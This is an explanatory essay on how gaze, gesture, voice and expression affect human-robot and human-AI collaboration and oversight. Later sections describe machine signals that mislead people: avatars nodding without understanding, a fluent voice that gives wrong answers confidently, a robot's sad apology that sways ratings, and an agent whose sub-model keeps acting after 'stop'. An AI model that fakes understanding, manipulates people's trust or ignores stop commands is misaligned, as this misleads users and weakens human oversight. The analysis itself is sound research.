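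A robot's gaze may also help less than a person's. *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* (2026) reports that a person's gaze reflexively draws a partner's eyes to the same object, but a robot's gaze doesn't do this reliably, and in one study it worked only after the robot had made eye contact. People also spend longer looking at a robot than they would at a human partner in the same task, which takes their eyes off the work.

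### Movement that helps people start sooner

In the online experiments on legible motion, people only watched videos. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested legible motion in a task that a person and a robot did together. A two-armed robot fetched coloured cups for tea orders, and the participant had to gather ingredients that matched the colour of the cup. Participants could start sooner if they could tell early which cup the robot was reaching for.

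Each of the 18 participants worked with three kinds of movement. The legible reach was exaggerated to reveal its goal, and the predictable reach was direct. The third kind, which the researchers call functional, avoided obstacles but otherwise wandered. They deliberately chose functional paths that revealed little about the goal, so this kind is close to the worst case.

When two cups stood close together, people worked out the goal 33% sooner with the legible reach than with the direct one, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with the legible reach. When the cups were far apart, the two reaches worked equally well, because even the direct one soon made the goal obvious.

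The time saved did not clearly shorten the whole job. People finished gathering their ingredients slightly sooner on average with the legible reach, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). In the videos, some people guessed the cup early, began, and then looked back at the robot to make sure. The robot was also slower at its part than the people were at theirs, so even a quicker participant could not have completed an order earlier. In a real workshop, the gain would depend on whether people learn to trust the early signal and whether their part of the work is the slower one.

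The participants' opinions would have been a poor guide to how the robot moved. They tended to rate the legible reach as more predictable, and some described the direct reach as inefficient. When 16 other people watched the movements online without having to coordinate with the robot, they chose the direct reach as the one they had expected about 70% of the time. People who find a movement easy to work with seem to come to believe that it is the natural one.

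### What each channel adds for two people

*Unlocking Understanding* (Ghamandi, Kattoju and colleagues, 2024) compared every combination of voice, gesture and gaze, which could help designers choose if they can give a remote partner only one. In a virtual room, 25 pairs of people worked as mentor and mentee. The mentor could see a model made of shapes and wires, and the mentee had to build it with parts from a shelf. Gaze meant head direction, which the partner could see in the virtual room. Each pair did the task seven times, and a run ended only when the model was correct, so the times include fixing mistakes.

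| What the pair could use | Average time |
|---|---|
| Voice | 203 s |
| Gestures | 203 s |
| Head gaze | 164 s |
| Voice and head gaze | 167 s |
| Gestures and head gaze | 163 s |
| Voice and gestures | 150 s |
| All three | 143 s |

Voice alone and gestures alone were each significantly slower than all five other conditions, and no other differences were significant. Adding head gaze therefore helped a lot when pairs had only voice or only gestures, but when they already had both, it saved just seven seconds, which was not statistically significant. For these pairs, pointing already showed which part the mentor meant, and gaze mostly repeated that information.

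In the conversations, pairs who had only voice mixed up directions, as in "no wait my left, your right". With only gestures, mentors couldn't point precisely at the shelf from where they stood, so they walked back and forth between the shelf and the table. Head gaze worked at both distances.

Mentees rated head gaze alone as significantly more difficult than all three channels together, although it was not significantly slower. Both mentors and mentees most often chose the full combination as their favourite.

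An earlier mixed-reality study by Huidong Bai and colleagues (2020) found that neither eye gaze nor hand gestures alone improved on voice, but the two together did. The value of gaze may therefore depend on whether the system shows eye or head direction, and on how far away the objects are. Both partners in these studies were human, and an AI system that misreads some gestures and looks would gain less from them.

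### Assistants that follow the eyes

In several recent trials, people directed these signals at machines. In *GEAR* (Shahid, Moroncelli and colleagues, 2025), a robot fetched parts for 30 people assembling objects, who directed it with their gaze or a touchscreen. Gaze required less physical effort, especially in the more complex of the two assemblies, and people still performed well. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes a similar study in which 16 people wearing headsets selected parts for a robot. They were faster when they looked at a part than when they pointed a virtual ray at it from the hand. They confirmed each choice with a pinch in both cases, and did not find either method significantly more usable.

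*Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) reports a bigger effect. Its 16 participants used a robot arm to pick up rocks and put them down, sometimes while monitoring something else. They took 47.7 seconds per rock with a joystick and 18.4 seconds with the gaze-assisted system, and most of the difference came from grasping (27.8 seconds against 6.6). But the gaze-assisted system also automated some of the arm's movement, whereas participants using the joystick steered the arm themselves. A fair test of gaze would keep the automation the same and compare gaze with another way of choosing a rock, such as a mouse click.

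How a system uses gaze can matter as much as whether it has gaze data. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Impact of Gaze-Based Interaction and Augmentation on Human-Robot Collaboration in Critical Tasks* (2025) compared using head direction to control a robot directly with using it to enhance part of the display. The enhanced display cut task time by more than 60% and mental load by 38%. This fits the "Midas touch" problem, since a stray look sends a head-controlled robot the wrong way but does little harm when it only affects the display.

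Programmers work at a screen, where eye trackers are most reliable. In *GazeCopilot*, Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis (2025) asked 25 developers to read messy code while a tracker recorded their eyes. The system checked four measures, including how long the eyes rested on one spot and how much the pupils widened. If a measure crossed a threshold, the system added a sentence about it to a request for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The request ended with "Improve the code." In a second condition, the developers wrote their own requests, and in a third, the system sent a fixed request that listed all four signs of difficulty.

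Developers understood the rewritten code more accurately when the request was generated from their eye data than when they wrote the request themselves (p = 0.012) or the system sent a fixed request (p = 0.014). They also understood this code faster than the code from their own requests, and found it more readable.

The reason this worked is less clear. Elfares and colleagues believe that Copilot rewrote only the parts that had caused trouble. But the measures are averages over a whole reading session, and the paper's sample request contains no reference to particular lines of code, only a statement that the developer looked for a long time and worked hard. Copilot may simply change less when a request lists fewer problems. The researchers could test this by basing some developers' requests on someone else's gaze. If those requests worked equally well, the benefit would have little to do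 with the individual developer's gaze.

Gaze can also be shared in the other direction, from an expert to a learner. For *GazePrinter*, Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues (2026) recorded where experts looked in two collections of code, showed this as visual cues in a code editor, and tested the cues with 40 novices. Those who saw the cues went through the files in an order closer to the experts'. The paper also reports signs of reduced time and mental load, but it establishes an effect only on reading order, and a novice can follow an expert's order without knowing what the expert was looking for.

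Good evidence is harder to find for teaching and surgery. Much of the research on these signals is still at an early stage. For example, according to *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, the evaluation of GazePointAR, the voice assistant for headsets, consisted of an exploratory laboratory study with 12 people and a five-day diary by a researcher.

### Following a whole group

An assistant for a team has to keep track of what several people have agreed on. James Pustejovsky, Nikhil Krishnaswamy and their colleagues have studied this for years, often using a task in which three people find the weights of coloured blocks with a balance scale. In one recording, a participant places a block on the scale and says, "that looks like it might be about even". The participant's hand shows that the remark is about the green block.

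Two 2024 papers, *Multimodal Design for Interactive Collaborative Problem-Solving Support* (VanderHoeven, Bradford and colleagues) and *Speech Is Not Enough* (Palmer, Zhu and colleagues), describe how a system could combine such evidence.

| Channel | What it can add | How the system gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Claims, questions and plans | Speech recognition |
| Sound of the voice | Whether a remark is a question, or sarcastic | Measurements of pitch, rhythm and similar features |
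| Pointing | Which object "this" or "that" means | A cone extended from the finger into the scene |
| Gaze | What or whom people are attending to | A line from between the ears through the nose |
| Posture | Whether someone is taking part or has withdrawn | Body positions from a depth camera |
| Actions | What people have actually done | Tracking of hands and objects |

The gaze method measures head direction, so it would make the same mistakes as the models that ignored the eyes. That may still be enough to tell whether a student is facing the group. Palmer and colleagues want their system to detect, for example, when one student has talked for 30 seconds and the others have lost interest, which speech alone would not show. They demonstrated the system with actors and report no accuracy figures or effects on learning.

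*Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which three "directors" each see a different side of the same LEGO structure, and a fourth person, the builder, sees none of it. Only the builder may touch the blocks, so the directors have to combine what they know through speech and gesture. Human annotators recorded what people in ten groups said, showed and did.

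The researchers gave these written records to language models and asked what the structure looked like. They also wrote a program that followed three rules: people believe what they see, act on and say. When at least two people accept a claim, such as "the green block is on the red one", the program adds it to their common ground. If someone doubts the claim, the program removes that person from the people who share it, and if someone rejects it, the program deletes the claim.

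The score measures the overlap between two lists of facts about the structure. It is twice the number of facts that appear on both lists, divided by the total length of the two lists. If a model's list and the true list each have ten facts and five match, the score is 0.5. The table gives averages over the nine groups that succeeded. In each cell, the first number is the average score after each turn and the second is the score for the finished structure.

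| | From actions only | From speech, gestures and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.22 / 0.05 | 0.12 / 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.28 / 0.11 | 0.14 / 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5 as backup | 0.38 / 0.16 | 0.03 / 0.25 |
| Program with three rules | not tested | 0.06 / 0.37 |

With the extra channels, all three models did worse at following the task turn by turn but better at describing the finished structure. Zhu and colleagues suggest that speech and gestures are mostly noise when a model sees only a short stretch of conversation, and become useful once it has enough context. That is plausible, but the two tests also required different answer formats. The models filled in a grid for each side of the structure in the actions-only test and listed relations between blocks in the other, which may explain part of the difference.

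The models' accounts of what the group believed also differed from the program's. GPT-5 came closest, with an overlap of 0.29 per turn and 0.36 overall. Two models matched the program perfectly on the tenth group, which had failed the task after almost an hour, but that group was so confused that there was hardly any common ground to list. The models correctly listed little or nothing. An assistant that can recognize a lack of common ground could, for example, suggest that the group stop and compare what each person sees, though one group is weak evidence that models can do this.

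The task would be harder for a live system, which would have to recognise the words, gestures and blocks itself. Even people find some of this difficult. The two annotators whose records Zhu and colleagues compared mostly agreed on what a gesture meant but often disagreed on whether there had been one. Their agreement score was 0.85 for gestures both had noticed, but only 0.50 when gestures marked by just one of them were included.

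### When a channel helps

A gesture or a look is most useful when the words and the situation leave some doubt. That is why the legible reach helped only when the cups stood close together. If Maria asks for "the wrench" and there is only one on the bench, pointing at it adds nothing. Difficulty seems to matter in a similar way. *Robot nonverbal behavior improves task performance in difficult collaborations* (Admoni, Weng and colleagues, 2016) found that a robot's nonverbal signals made little difference in an easy task. When people had more steps to memorise or something interrupted them, the signals improved their recall and helped them finish sooner. Tests with simple tasks may therefore underestimate what such signals can do.

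Gaze and speech are also useful when people's hands are busy. Someone holding a part in place has to put it down to use a touchscreen. In the lunar study, a second task slowed people down by about 8% more with the joystick than with the gaze-assisted system. This suggests that gaze also leaves more attention free, although the automation may again explain the difference.

Both partners also need access to the same workspace, and whichever partner sees a mistake has to respond to it. GPT-4.1 could do this when it had a picture of the board, but not when it had to ask for the information. Pointing and looking are much less useful if another object hides the target, and in a larger team people would have to follow several partners' gazes at once. Some instructions also need words. Maria can show Tom which bolt to tighten by looking at it, but she has to tell him how tight it should be.

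## Do these signals help people oversee machines?

A robot that works smoothly with Tom may still be about to loosen the wrong cable. Oversight here means being able to notice, understand and stop what a system is about to do, which takes more than standing next to it. Liming Zhu, in a keynote summarised in ICMI's *Proceedings of the 27th International Conference on Multimodal Interaction* (2025), described meaningful oversight as real influence over a system, in contrast to "symbolic presence".

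Signals from both machines and people can support oversight. A machine can show people what it will do next or how sure it is. It can also check whether its supervisor is watching, and stop when that person tells it to.

### Lights, gestures and projected paths

Legible motion lets people infer a robot's goal from its path, but a robot can also announce the goal. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing so in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*. They showed 210 people online videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and asked which of six things it would do next.

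| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

Text and speech had an obvious advantage because they named the action, as in "TURNING LEFT". More worryingly, people who saw no signal were usually wrong but rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7. Body movement made them three times as accurate and slightly less confident.

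Some videos contained conflicting signals, such as a robot that leaned left while announcing a right turn in text. Such a conflict is a good reason to suspect a fault, but viewers were no less confident than when they saw no signal, and their trust in the robot fell only slightly.

Online videos can make signals look clearer than they are. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026), Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues tested the same messages online with 97 people and in a Munich science museum with 139. A wheeled robot signalled with either a strip of lights or a small humanoid robot mounted on top, which spoke, pointed and turned its head. People chose the right meaning 65% of the time online but only 35% of the time in the museum, where they watched in groups.

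| Message | Understood from lights | Understood from the humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| "I need attention" | 39% | 85% |
| "I am turning" | 33% | 77% |
| "Something went wrong" | 77% | 91% |

Red lights worked fairly well for errors, probably because people already know what they mean. The humanoid depended heavily on its voice. When it signalled that an obstacle was blocking its way, 54% of people recognised a problem if it spoke and 28% if it only gestured, compared with 77% for the red light.

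A vehicle can also project its path onto the ground. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces*, Yue, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in virtual reality with 18 people, showing them where small automated vehicles would go over the next three seconds. People felt safer, trusted the vehicles more and found walking among them less demanding. With several vehicles, though, seven people had trouble telling when one was slowing or stopping. The study relied on ratings and interviews, so it doesn't show whether people predicted the vehicles' movements more accurately or whether their greater trust was warranted.

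### When people follow the signal instead of the machine

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when a clear signal is wrong. Sixty people crossed a virtual road in front of an automated car. The researchers told them that a band of white light on the car meant it was giving way. This was true the first 18 times the light came on in the main trials. The 19th time, the car kept going at 48 km/h.

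Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 were on the road when the car passed. Most participants had stopped at the kerb, and these 19 set off after the light came on, although they could see the car and might have noticed that it wasn't slowing down. After six more correct signals, the light failed again, and only five people were on the road. The first failure had made most people more careful, but on a real road it could kill someone.

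The participants had good reason to trust the light, because the researchers had vouched for it and it had always been right. On a real car, the light could mislead people even when it works properly, for example if it comes on because the car is giving way to someone else.

In Lee, Sidorov and colleagues' *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (2024), an approaching car slowed down either to let the pedestrian cross or to join a queue at a red light. In the trials with a signal, the car gave the same signal in both cases, so the signal carried no information about why the car was slowing. The analysis covered 29 people in virtual reality. The table shows how often they crossed while the car was still between 6 and 39 metres away.

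| | Car giving way | Car joining the queue |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 21% | 11% |
| Slowly pulsing light band | 21% | 7% |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% |

Flashing headlights led to more early crossings, and to more collisions than the light band. British drivers often flash their headlights to let someone go first, so participants probably applied a meaning they already knew. They became more cautious as the trials went on. People understand a familiar signal easily, which makes it dangerous when a machine uses it to mean something else.

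### When a hesitation carries information

A signal such as a doubtful tone of voice or a light on a car informs people only if it varies with the truth. Suppose a voice assistant answers 1,000 of Maria's questions and gets 800 right, hesitating on 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant answers | 160 | 120 | 57% |
| Fluent answers | 640 | 80 | 89% |

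If Maria checks only the 280 hesitant answers, she finds 120 of the 200 mistakes. She would find about 56 by checking 280 answers at random. The hesitations therefore save her a lot of work, even though most of them come before correct answers. The other 80 mistakes sound fluent, and she may be less likely to catch them than if the assistant had never hesitated.

The ratio between the two hesitation rates determines how much Maria learns from a hesitation. Before she hears the tone, the odds that an answer is wrong are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. The assistant hesitates three times as often on wrong answers as on right ones, so a hesitation multiplies the odds by three, to 3 to 4, which is a 43% chance of a mistake. A fluent answer multiplies the odds by 40/80, or one half, to 1 to 8, which is an 11% chance of a mistake.

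If the assistant instead hesitates on 28% of both its right and its wrong answers, Maria still hears 280 hesitations, but the ratio is one. Hesitant and fluent answers are each right 80% of the time, so checking the hesitant ones is no better than checking at random.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier findings that models writing in English were less accurate when they expressed certainty. Someone who trusted those expressions when judging answers would do worse than someone who ignored them.

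Developers can't make a voice convey uncertainty accurately just by adding "um". A speech model can learn hesitations from recordings of people, but those hesitations came from the speakers' own difficulties and don't show when the model is likely to be wrong. Developers would need an estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong, a rule that links tone to that estimate, and tests on the kinds of questions users ask.

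### How listeners hear doubt

In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) investigated which tones of voice sound certain or dishonest. They used software to randomly vary the pitch, loudness and speed of made-up words. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs of recordings and chose the more certain voice in each. In another session, they chose the more dishonest one. The researchers compared the chosen recordings with the rejected ones to find which features influenced the choices.

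Voices sounded more certain when they were faster, started louder and fell in pitch towards the end. Average pitch made no clear difference. Almost the same pattern made voices sound honest, so a machine that speaks slowly with rising pitch to express doubt may also sound dishonest. Context can reduce this problem. In a second experiment, listeners who thought they were hearing answers to a difficult task judged certainty from these features, while those who thought they were hearing poker players differed more in how they judged honesty.

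Across four studies with 115 listeners, Goupil and colleagues also found that people recognised the pattern across languages and that it affected their memory for spoken words. The researchers suggest that the pattern originally comes from mental effort, which slows and disturbs speech. If so, people sound doubtful partly because they are having difficulty, whereas in a machine the same sound is a design choice. The experiments tested what listeners hear, not whether the speakers were unsure. Listeners who heard the same pair twice made the same choice only 70% of the time, so people would miss some hesitations even in a perfectly honest voice.

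A confident tone also improves impressions of machines. In *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025), 40 Chinese listeners generally rated both human and AI-cloned voices more favourably when they sounded confident.

Hesitation doesn't always lower people's opinion of a machine. Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, had people take turns naming pictures with a speech agent. One version of the agent said "uh" or "um" before naming a picture, and the other spoke fluently. Before the task, people rated the two similarly for competence and dependability. Afterwards, the fluent agent's rating had fallen and the hesitant one's had not. The hesitations didn't indicate which answers were right, but they seem to have affected people's opinion of the agent. The analysis included only 56 people, and they didn't have to rely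 on the agent for anything important.

### From hearing doubt to making better decisions

People can notice that a machine is uncertain and still make no better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy in which a system displayed its confidence. People followed the system more often when its confidence was high, but their decisions didn't improve, because the cases that were hard for the system were hard for them too. In another study the paper describes, hedging made people accept fewer answers but did not improve their accuracy.

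More elaborate advice can have a similarly limited effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared an overall recommendation with versions that added a separate recommendation for each type of evidence, an explanation, or both. People followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice in 61.8% of cases with the simplest version and 66.9% with the fullest. The rate rose because people followed the advice more often and it was usually right, but they had not become better at telling good advice from bad. When they overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

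Both experiments used displays, and there is less evidence on spoken advice. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 people made a diagnosis and then heard an AI recommendation. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of trials where it agreed. Whether the voice sounded human or machine-like made no detectable difference, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The study did not vary how doubtful the voice sounded.

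An AI system's expression of doubt may be more useful when it comes with an action the person can take. *Second Chances* tested a voice assistant for nuclear inspections with people who checked a container's seal for tampering. Participants trusted the assistant more when it suggested a second measurement than when it required one or didn't mention one. They also became better at recognising when nothing was wrong. Similarly, some experiments with written answers suggest that hedges can prompt people to check a cited source.

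No published trial seems to have linked a machine's tone to its actual error rate and then measured what listeners do. Even a well-calibrated tone could become tiresome. *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026), a paper on spoken navigation, supports verbal hedging but warns that too much could tire users and weaken their trust in reliable answers. Maria's assistant sounds hesitant about 280 answers, and 160 of them are right. She might stop checking unless it sounds hesitant only about answers that matter, such as how tight to make a brake bolt.

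### Checking that the supervisor is watching

A machine can also monitor its supervisor. The best-documented example is driver monitoring, in which a small infrared camera on the steering column or dashboard films the driver's face. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and how far the eyelids are open. Long or frequent eye closures suggest drowsiness, and long looks away from the road suggest distraction.

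The EU has required distraction warnings in newly approved car models since July 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The rules mainly cover drivers looking down, for example at a phone in the lap. The system must warn a driver who does this for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at speeds between 20 and 50 km/h. At 100 km/h, a car covers almost 100 metres in 3.5 seconds.

In a 2006 analysis of 100 cars fitted with cameras and sensors, Sheila Klauer and colleagues found that looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. This suggests the EU's warning often comes late, but an earlier one would interrupt drivers more often.

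Some evidence that warnings change behaviour comes from lorries. Michael Fitzharris and colleagues reported in 2017 that warnings in the cab reduced signs of fatigue at the wheel by 66%, and by 95% when the driver's employer was also alerted and gave immediate feedback. These figures are for episodes of fatigue, not crashes. It is too early to know how many crashes the EU's requirement has prevented.

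Monitoring has a different purpose when the car steers itself, because the driver may have to take over in an emergency. A 2019 review of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over more slowly when they were holding a device or doing something else they had to look at. A camera can detect both. But taking the wheel quickly only helps if the driver understands what is happening.

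People can watch the road and still fail to take over from an automated car, as Trent Victor and colleagues showed in 2018. On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag on the road. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle, when a monitoring camera would have classified them as attentive. The researchers had explained the system's limits beforehand, but many drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

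Drivers can also learn to satisfy the monitoring system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 on 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. They learned to respond quickly to its reminders, which mostly depended on pressure on the steering wheel, but they also looked away and did other things more around the reminders.

A camera is therefore much better at detecting that a supervisor has stopped watching than at confirming that they understand. If Maria were supervising a robot, a better check of her understanding would be to ask her now and then what it is about to do, because she could answer only if she had followed the work. Such questions would interrupt her, so they suit slow or risky jobs better than continuous ones.

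A person or system also has to act on what the camera records. Before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, a camera inside the car recorded the safety driver repeatedly looking down, but no system used the footage to warn her.

### Saying "stop"

European machinery rules require most machines to have an emergency stop that is easy to see and quick to reach, and the machine must stay stopped until someone resets it. It would help if workers could also stop a robot by raising a palm, or by saying "stop" when their hands are full.

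A spoken "stop" takes time to work. Suppose the word takes 0.4 seconds to say, the software needs 0.3 seconds to recognise it, and the robot's arm needs 0.3 seconds to brake. An arm moving at 25 cm per second could travel up to 25 cm after a worker starts to speak. A button avoids the first two delays, but it stops the arm sooner only if the worker can reach it in less than 0.7 seconds.

Little published evidence seems to exist on how reliably current AI models respond to spoken or gestured stop commands in real workshops, but there are good reasons for caution. Tools are noisy, and people in danger shout, which changes the sound of their speech. They may also say "no, no, no" or just gasp. A system that recognises 95% of commands misses one in 20, and repeating the word may not help if a drill is still drowning it out. A raised palm has to be in the camera's view, and in the pointing tests,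 models often ignored the hand altogether.

False alarms are a smaller problem. A robot that stops because someone mentions a bus stop wastes a few seconds, so designers can make it oversensitive as long as stopping suddenly is safe. A sudden stop may not be safe if the robot is holding something heavy.

An AI agent that falls silent when interrupted may not have stopped acting. In Thinking Machines Lab's design, for example, the model that talks passes longer jobs to a second model. If "stop" reached only the first model, the second would go on ordering the wrong part. A reliable stop command would have to reach every part of the system, preferably through a simple detector that doesn't rely on the language model to interpret the command. Even with such a command, the system should keep a physical stop button.

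### Does live conversation keep people involved?

Thinking Machines Lab argues that current interfaces leave too little room for people. According to VentureBeat, the company believes turn-based systems make users "contort themselves" by writing questions like e-mails and saving up their thoughts. The company calls this a "collaboration bottleneck". If a system can listen and watch while it works, people can correct it early and don't have to specify everything in advance.

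The argument is plausible for work that people can follow as it happens. When Tom reaches for the small wrench, Maria has about a second to say "not that one". She would only learn from a written report afterwards that he had used the wrong tool. Making frequent small corrections may also keep her familiar with the state of the job, so she could take over more easily.

But people need a good reason to interrupt as well as the ability to do it. The drivers on the test track could have braked at any time. A lively conversation might even make supervision harder, since Maria would have to follow the robot and talk to it at the same time. Nobody seems to have tested whether people catch more of an AI system's mistakes in live conversation than by reading a written plan.

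Conversation also leaves less time to reflect, because people expect quick answers and many voice assistants treat a short pause as the end of a turn. If an assistant proposes to replace all the brake cables and asks "Shall I go ahead?", Maria may say yes before she has thought about the cost.

Speech also lacks what Clark and Brennan call reviewability, because she can't look back at it. With a written plan, she can compare step nine with step two, notice that something is missing and show the plan to a colleague. She has to remember a spoken plan or ask the assistant to repeat it, and the wording may change.

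A sensible compromise would be to use speech for corrections during the work and text for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse. The assistant could display the plan, stay silent while Maria reads it, and wait for her to approve it on the screen.

### What the log leaves out

Organisations often rely on logs to find out later what a system did and who approved it. If the log is a transcript, it may contain only "Shall I go ahead?" and "Yes". The transcript would be the same whether Maria said yes firmly after reading the plan or quietly after a long pause while looking for a missing screw.

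*Hear2Act* (2026), a test of whether assistants respond to tone, uses the label "reluctant acceptance" for replies whose words seem to accept a recommendation although the speaker sounds hesitant. A transcript of such a reply shows only the acceptance, and may omit even an "um". *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) warns that counts of fillers from automatic transcripts may be unreliable, and that they don't capture gradual changes in tone.

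*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversation records show what users say next but mostly not what they believe or decide. A text chat at least preserves everything the two sides sent each other, but a transcript of a spoken conversation leaves out part of the message, so it can't show whether "this one" referred to the right cable.

Keeping the audio and video would fill some of these gaps, but it would also create a detailed record of workers' voices, faces and movements. The EU's rules for driver monitoring instead limit the data that the car may keep. For most work, a smaller record would be enough. It could include the exact plan on the screen, when Maria had it open, which object the system took "this one" to mean, and a separate confirmation for anything dangerous. An investigator still wouldn't know what she was thinking, but could tell what she had the chance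 to see before she said yes.

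## How can a machine's voice, gaze and expression mislead people?

When Maria explains how to thread a brake cable and Tom nods, his nod gives her some evidence that he has followed. He could be pretending, but that is hard to keep up through a whole conversation, because nods and murmurs have to come at the right places and finding those places takes attention. In 2000, Janet Bavelas, Linda Coates and Trudy Johnson published an experiment in which people listened to a stranger's story about a narrow escape, some of them while counting the words that began with "t". Those who counted gave fewer responses, especially responses that fit a particular moment, such as wincing at a dangerous part. The storytellers did not know about the counting, yet they told their stories less well.

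Tone of voice also depends partly on the speaker's state. If Goupil and colleagues are right that mental effort slows and disturbs speech, a person struggling for an answer will often sound like it.

A generated nod need not depend on understanding. Developers can train an on-screen character on recordings of people in conversation, so that it learns to nod where human listeners nodded. Listeners often nod after a pause or a change in pitch, so the character can time many of its nods from the sound alone, whether or not any part of the system has worked out which cable Maria means. It can do this all day. People who read its signals as they would read Tom's may wrongly conclude that the system has understood them, that its answers are right, that it feels something, or that it is a person.

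### Nods without understanding

Speakers use nods to decide when to stop explaining, so a false nod can do more harm than a blank face. This happened in an experiment by Breazeal and colleagues, when the robot Leonardo nodded by accident.

Newer on-screen characters respond much more convincingly. On 1 October 2026, the San Francisco company Tavus presented Griffin, a model that takes in live video and sound and generates a talking, moving person in reply. The launch page, Tavus' *Griffin*, lists "a nod of acknowledgment to signal understanding" among the things people do without thinking, and Tavus says Griffin "nods along" too.

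Some test results suggest that the model is better at looking attentive than at noticing what the other person does. The Russian news report *ИИ научился притворяться человеком настолько хорошо, что за минуту обманул почти каждого* (Antipov, 2026) gives its scores on VideoFDB, an NVIDIA benchmark based on 237 clips of real video calls. The preview version, Griffin-Lite, scored 3.73 out of 5 for noticing signals such as pauses, gaze and facial expressions, compared with 4.20 for people. It scored 3.83 for its own reactions, compared with 3.92 for people, so the gap was about five times as large for noticing. The two scores measure different things, so the gaps may not be directly comparable, but people who judge the model's attention by its reactions would probably overestimate it.

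Companies often measure whether users feel understood, which doesn't show whether the system understood them. In Tavus' *Avatar Arena* (2026), people made up a story with characters from several providers. Tavus' character scored 0.35 points higher than its rivals on how understood people felt, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). Even a significant difference would not have shown that the character followed the story better, because well-timed nods could produce the same feeling.

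### A fluent voice and a wrong answer

A human expert's voice often changes when a question goes beyond what the expert knows. In a chained voice assistant, the speech synthesiser receives only the text of the reply. Unless the text contains a hedge, the synthesiser reads a correct torque setting and an invented one in the same assured tone.

Speech can also make information seem more accurate. In a 2024 experiment by Michelle Cohn and colleagues, 2,165 Americans used a simulated AI system that replied either in text alone or in both text and speech. People rated the information as more accurate when they could also hear it. In another 2024 experiment by Mateusz Dubiel and colleagues, 101 people chose between options that synthetic voices presented. The quality of the voice affected their choices regardless of what the options were.

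In the small study *What's the Difference?*, however, a human-sounding voice did not detectably change how often people revised their own diagnosis. Such revisions are a closer measure of reliance than ratings are. A voice may raise ratings of accuracy more than it changes decisions that people have already thought about.

None of these experiments establishes the most worrying possibility, that people accept more wrong answers because of how the answers sound. This is plausible, since anything that makes people accept more answers without helping them tell good ones from bad will usually make them accept more wrong ones. But the size of the effect is unknown.

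Companies sometimes present the same effect as a benefit. Tavus tells prospective customers that mirroring a user's tone and pace builds trust, and that face-to-face interaction "increases perceived competence". If the system is no more competent than before, the added trust only makes users less likely to check its work.

### The robot that looked sorry

In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) tested how people respond to a robot that shows regret. Each of 21 participants made an omelette with a humanoid robot that handed them polystyrene eggs. They met the robot three times, under the names A, B and C, and then chose one version for a job as a kitchen assistant.

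Robot A said nothing and made no mistakes. Robot B also said nothing, but it dropped an egg and then tried a different way of handing eggs over. Robot C dropped an egg too, but it could talk. It asked whether people were ready, apologized with an exaggerated sad expression, and said it would try something different.

| | A: silent, no mistake | B: silent, dropped an egg | C: talked, dropped an egg |
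|---|---|---|---|
| People who chose it | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Average trust (out of 5) | 2.57 | 2.00 | 2.66 |
| Average satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.76 |

People trusted the apologetic robot significantly more than the silent one that made the same mistake, and about as much as the one that made none. Most preferred the apologetic robot, even though the work took 50% longer and it failed to understand speech in at least nine sessions.

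At the end, the robot asked whether it had done well and whether it had got the job. Many participants found this uncomfortable. One answered "maybe", then said "yes" when the robot did not recognise the word, and afterwards chose Robot A on the questionnaire. Another wrote "emotional blackmail" on his notepad. A third said the robot's face had looked sad when he turned it down. The researchers had not programmed any reaction at that point, so he apparently imagined the expression after seeing a sad one earlier.

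Robot C differed from Robot B in several ways at once, some of them useful, so it would be too simple to say that its sad face won it undeserved trust. Its questions told people when to hold out their hands, so they had reason to find it easier to work with. Trust in all three robots was also low, with averages below the middle of the scale. The setting was a pretend kitchen, where a dropped egg did no harm, and two of the people who chose Robot C said they might choose differently for a job at work.

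The experiment gives clearer evidence that a robot's expressions can distort what people report. If a company asked workers to give their ratings directly to the robot, the ratings might be kinder than the workers' real opinions, and the company might choose the wrong robot for its production line.

### The robot that looked back

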